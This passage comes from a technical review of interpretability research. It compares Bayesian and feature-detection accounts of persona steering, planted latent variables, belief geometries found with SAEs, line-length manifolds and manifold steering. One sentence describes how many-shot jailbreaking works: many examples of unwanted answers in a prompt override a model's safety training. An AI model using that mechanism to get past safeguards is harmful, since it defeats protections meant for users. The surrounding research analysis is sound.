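The Bayesian account also offers a way to combine prompting with steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples in a prompt supply evidence for a concept, while steering changes its prior probability. The concept might be a persona, such as a narcissist, with the model's usual behaviour as the alternative. For *N* examples of the persona and a steering strength of *m*, the log-odds of the persona are

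log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant *b* is the log of the prior odds without steering, *a* measures the effect of the steering vector, and γ and α determine how fast evidence accumulates. The logistic function turns the log-odds into the probability that an answer fits the persona. This probability passes one half when the log-odds are zero, at

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The table gives the probabilities for made-up values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

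| Examples in the prompt | Steering −1 | No steering | Steering +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 36 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

Without steering, the first 16 examples have little visible effect, but between 16 and 64 the probability rises from 12% to 88%. Near the crossover, a small change in steering has a similarly large effect. The log-odds change smoothly throughout, and the behaviour looks sudden only because the logistic function is steep in the middle. The same pattern would explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt with many examples of unwanted answers eventually overcomes a model's training against them.

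Bigelow and colleagues tested the model mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples and five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each example asked whether the respondent would say a given statement, and the answer that matched the persona was "yes" half the time. The steering vector was the difference between average activations for answers that matched the persona and answers that did not. For steering strengths not used to fit the model, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and predicted and measured crossover points correlated at 0.97.

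The model's predictions failed when steering was very strong, and steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. In some other language models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The model also has four adjustable constants and was fitted to averages over many prompts.

Two parts of the formula are hard to reconcile with a literal Bayesian reading. An ideal observer who treats the examples as independent would gain the same amount of evidence from each, so the log-odds would grow in proportion to *N*. Language models' measured learning curves are flatter than that, so the formula discounts later examples with the exponent 1 − α. The steering term also need not be a prior, since a fixed piece of evidence in every prompt would add a constant to the log-odds in the same way.

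A feature detector would also produce this equation. If examples and steering both push activations along one direction, and the output is a logistic function of the position along it, their effects add up as inputs to a single logistic unit do. Supporting the inferential reading would require measuring how informative the examples are. Under Bayes' rule, an example that contradicts the persona should lower the log-odds by an amount that depends on how much more often the model's usual behaviour produces such answers than the persona does. The experiments did not test this, because all the examples in these prompts fitted the target behaviour.

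## Experiments that apply two descriptions to one network

The formula that Bigelow and colleagues used for prompts and steering is equally consistent with Bayesian inference and feature detection. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply two descriptions to the same network in ways that can distinguish between them. Some use dictionary features to create or find a hidden variable and then look for beliefs about it. Others test whether a group of features is better described as a single curve.

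### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

In the experiments on hidden Markov models, a known process generated all of the network's input. Nobody can write down the process that generates English, so there is no way to compute the correct beliefs for ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, worked around this by adding one known variable to text written by a language model.

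The teacher, which wrote the text, was Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea chose eight directions from an SAE for one of its middle layers. The directions were nearly perpendicular, were not active together in natural text, and changed the teacher's output when added. At every token, Jerpelea steered the teacher along exactly one of them, chosen by a ring-shaped Markov chain. The active direction stayed the same with probability 95% and changed to each of its two neighbours on the ring with probability 2.5%, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. The eight directions had no natural order, so any ring in a network trained on the text would have to come from the chain.

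The teacher generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. A student transformer with 110 million parameters then trained from scratch on this text, without access to the teacher or the chain.

An "optimal observer" computes the correct beliefs with the update rule for hidden Markov models. It is given the chain and the teacher's next-token probabilities under each of the eight directions. The calculation is exact only if earlier steering affects later tokens solely through the visible text. Jerpelea therefore rebuilt the teacher's stored record of the earlier text at every token, without steering.

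One control student trained on unsteered text from the same teacher. The other trained on text steered along the same eight directions, with the same 95% chance of keeping the current direction, but each change could lead to any of the other seven. This second control could learn to recognise the directions, but its training text had no ring structure to learn.

On documents from the ring chain, a linear probe recovered the observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 for the student and 0.41 for the second control. The state the probe rated most probable was the true one 57.7% of the time for the student and 52% for that control. Chance is 12.5%, and the optimal observer was right 76.2% of the time. For the control without steering, the probe had a low R² but still identified the true state more often than chance, because the eight directions also occur in ordinary language.

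Most of the student's score therefore comes from recognising which direction is active, which a set of feature detectors could do. The inferential description accounts for the remaining gap. Before the next token arrives, an observer who is certain of the current state and knows the ring gives each neighbour a probability of 2.5%, while one who expects uniform jumps gives it 0.7%. The student should therefore recognise a new state sooner than the control, but it should have no advantage before the first change in a document, because knowing the ring doesn't help there. As predicted, Jerpelea found that the two networks' scores coincided on that part of the text. This comparison is stricter than one with an untrained network because the control had learned the same eight directions.

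### The geometry of beliefs and the geometry of states

A belief is a list of eight probabilities, one for each state, and each token position gives one list. The possible beliefs form a shape with eight equally spaced corners, each representing certainty about one state. What Jerpelea calls concept geometry is the arrangement of only eight points, each the average activation for one state. A network could place these points at equal distances, at random or roughly on a ring. A linear probe could recover the beliefs in all three cases, as long as the points differ in enough directions.

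Jerpelea plotted the eight averages along their two main directions of variation, and in layers 9 to 11 of the student they appeared in the correct ring order. This was misleading, because the activations still carry traces of the previous state for a few tokens after a change, and the previous state is always a neighbour on the ring. If the eight states have perpendicular directions and a tenth of each state's average comes from each neighbour, the cosine is 0.24 between neighbouring averages, 0.02 between those two steps apart and 0 between the rest, so a ring appears even though the original directions don't form one.

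Jerpelea therefore recomputed the averages using only tokens before the first change in each document. The ring disappeared from the two main directions. To look for it in other planes, Jerpelea fitted the pattern

μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

where μᵢ is the average for state *i*, measured from the mean of all eight, and *u* and *v* are fitted vectors. This circle explained 38% of the variance among the averages at layer 11. There are 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, and the true order explained more than any other. In both controls, it ranked near the middle.

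The rank is more impressive than the percentage, because a randomly chosen order would give about 29% on average. Eight averages can vary in at most seven independent ways, and the circle covers two of them, so the mean percentage over all 2,520 orders must be 2/7.

The correction may also be incomplete. Even before the first change, a reader cannot know that no change has happened, so a sensible belief gives the neighbours more probability than the distant states. Suppose the average belief is 0.8 in the true state, 0.06 in each neighbour and 0.016 in each of the other five. If a network encodes these beliefs along eight perpendicular directions, the circle explains 34% of the variance even though the directions themselves form no ring. The second control would not show this pattern, because its beliefs give neighbours no extra probability. The result is therefore good evidence that the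 student learned the chain, but weaker evidence that the states have a ring-shaped arrangement apart from the beliefs about them. Comparing the states only where the student is nearly certain would help to separate such an arrangement from the effect of the beliefs.

This is a small study with one teacher, one set of directions and one ring. It includes no interventions, so it doesn't show that the student uses the beliefs or the ring. Jerpelea also notes that each direction may belong to other hidden variables in the teacher's text. Within these limits, the inferential description predicted more than the feature description. It specified in advance the correct beliefs and where the student's advantage should vanish, whereas a list of eight features doesn't explain their order.

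### Looking for beliefs in an existing model

Researchers did not put a known hidden variable in the text used to train existing language models, so a search for beliefs in these models has to start from the activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with an SAE of 16,384 entries. Levinson first grouped entries whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. A second network then described each group's contribution to the residual stream as a weighted mixture of a few extreme points, with weights that add up to 1. With three extreme points, the mixtures fill a triangle, as beliefs about three hidden states do.

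Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. It found a separate group for each process, and these groups predicted the correct states with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma-2-9B, it produced 13 candidate groups of 4 to 26 entries each. For comparison, Levinson sorted the entries into random groups, and three of these passed the same initial screening.

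A triangle alone does not show that the network represents a belief, since several entries could fill one simply by being active in different contexts. In that case, the best single entry should predict the next token as well as the mixture weights do. Levinson compared the two for 50 tokens. The weights predicted better in three candidates for points near the corners and in four for points inside the triangle, with two candidates in both counts. They predicted better in none of the random groups.

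The contrast between five of 13 and none of three is weaker than it looks, because if five of the 16 groups pass for reasons unrelated to how they were formed, all five will be among the 13 candidates 29% of the time. The weights also use every entry in a group, so they could outperform a single entry by combining several surface properties. Levinson raises this possibility for the candidate with the clearest result, whose three corners have no clear meaning. Comparing the weights with the best two or three entries would have been a stricter test.

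The steering results were also mixed. Levinson pushed activations towards a corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The best candidate, which seemed to represent grammatical person, scored 0.419, but one random group scored 0.358. The best candidate's weights were better predictors than single entries only near the corners. Inside the triangle, where a code for uncertainty should be most useful, they had no predictive power (an R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best entry).

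Levinson concludes that the results do not confirm the belief interpretation, because without a known hidden variable there is no correct posterior to compare the weights with. The inferential description led to a useful test, but for most candidates it only renames a triangle already found with the feature dictionary.

### Ten features or one curve

The number of characters since the last line break is easier to study because its value is known at every token. Language models need it to continue text with lines of fixed width, such as old emails. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to work out the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and check whether the next word fits. It receives tokens rather than characters, so none of these numbers are given in its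 input.

The researchers began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten features responded to the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and features for higher counts had wider ranges. As in coarse coding, the overlap between these ranges locates the count more precisely than one feature could.

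The researchers then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variance. Such a curve or curved surface is called a manifold. The ten feature directions lie along the curve, and combining the two or three that are active at each count reproduces it with slight kinks. The position on the curve and the strengths of the features therefore determine each other.

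The count lies along a curve in a few dimensions rather than one straight direction, although a linear probe predicts it with an R² of 0.985. On a straight line, the model would need a very large range of strengths to keep 150 counts distinguishable. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps nearby counts distinguishable with a smaller range and fewer dimensions.

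Interventions confirmed that the model uses this code. Removing the curve's dimensions greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose current line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to do this. These results do not favour either description, because the average for any count is both a point on the curve and a mixture of neighbouring features.

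The curve explains the next step better. Certain attention heads compare the current count with the line width. In a simplified version, count *i* lies at the angle *i*θ on a circle and width *k* lies at *k*θ. If a head rotates the count by a further angle δ, the match between the two is

cos(kθ − iθ − δ)

which is largest when k − i = δ/θ. With 2° per character and a rotation of 10°, the head responds most strongly when five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 140 characters wide. On a straight line, the product of count and width would grow with both and have no such peak. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the heads shift it along itself in a similar way. In terms of features, the same operation is a long table of weights between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax".

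One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters and cannot produce the curved code for this count by itself. After finding the first head, the researchers also used the geometry to predict that there would be others, and they found several with different offsets. But they had needed the features to get that far. An earlier attempt with only probes and interventions made little progress because the researchers were looking for the wrong quantities.

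The inferential description added little in this case. The researchers trained 150 probes whose outputs form a probability distribution over the counts, but they did not compare this distribution with a correct posterior or study how the model handles uncertainty.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The curve was much less clear in GPT-2, and models in that family correctly predicted fewer than 20% of line breaks. The study used no interventions. All its text was wrapped at 150 characters, so the count and the number of characters remaining always added up to the same total, and probing could not show which of the two a model represents.

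Dictionaries can divide a curve less neatly. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes used similar ranges of counts, though some features also split according to line width. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an SAE to represent a curve. It can use the same few entries for every point, with their strengths as coordinates, or use different entries for different stretches. In practice SAEs mix the two, and often have several redundant entries for one stretch. Two dictionaries could therefore disagree because they divide the same curve differently. This explanation differs from the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, because a continuous curve need not have a fixed set of atoms.

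### Moving along the curve

If a concept's values lie on a curve, steering in a straight line from one value to another takes the activations off the curve. On an evenly spaced circle of weekdays, for example, Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day has its usual activation.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what Llama 3.1 8B outputs along such paths. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities. They then moved the activations in small steps from one answer's average to another's, either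 in a straight line or along the activation curve.

Along the curve, probability passed through the days in order. On the straight path it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day. The experimenters measured how far each output was from the nearest point *q* on the curve of normal outputs, using the distance

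−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities of answer *i*. It is 0 for identical distributions and 0.35 between certainty about one day and an even split between that day and another. The first two columns of figures in the table give the average distance along the path, so lower is better.

| Task | Distance, straight path | Distance, along the curve | Match to the curve, straight path | Match to the curve, recovered path |
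|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The last two columns come from the reverse experiment. The researchers started with a path along the curve of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, measured by R².

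The first result is partly built into the test, because the activation curve passes through averages from ordinary questions, so activations on it should produce fairly ordinary outputs. The reverse experiment is more informative because it searched for the right outputs instead of aiming at the activation curve. However, it searched only within 32 of the dimensions used to fit that curve. Both kinds of path have the same endpoints, so someone who only wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday gains nothing by following the curve. Still, the curve predicted the order of the intermediate outputs, which a single direction from Monday to Thursday did not.

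An unusual output is not always an error. Under the inferential description, the midpoint between certainty about Monday and certainty about Wednesday is an even split between the two, not certainty about Tuesday. Ehrlich and colleagues blended the beliefs of a small network, and it behaved this way. Such a split would be unnatural by the distance that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Some of the jumps they observed could be probability shifting between two answers, but the unrelated words do not fit a simple mixture of weekdays.

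*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes the same choice for a model that infers the mean of a normal distribution. The experimenters steered the model's activations from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, along either a straight path or a curved one. On the straight path, the predicted distribution had become much wider by the time its mean reached 500, while on the curved path its standard deviation stayed close to the original 100. An even mixture of the two original distributions would have a standard deviation of 224. A wide distribution is appropriate if the mean is either 300 or 700, and a narrow one if it is about 500. An experimenter therefore has to decide which belief the model should have before judging the two paths.

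The method also worked for a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words that the model learned from a prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the position along one axis of the grid and had little effect on the position along the other. In all these tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the values in advance and examined only the next token. They have not tested concepts such as refusal or flattery, whose values have no obvious order.

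Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied a less orderly domain, about 2,000 personas in three open models. They tested whether the distance between two personas' activations predicts how similarly the model behaves under them. For Llama-3.1-8B, distance along a curved surface picked the more similar of two personas 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance. A flat measure that only reweights directions reached 64.3%, so about a third of the improvement needs no curvature. Steering along the surface helped mainly where the surface bends strongly. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports the same pattern in artificial data with adjustable curvature, where the advantage of non-linear steering grew with both curvature and steering strength. A single direction can therefore be adequate for small changes even if the whole concept lies on a curve.
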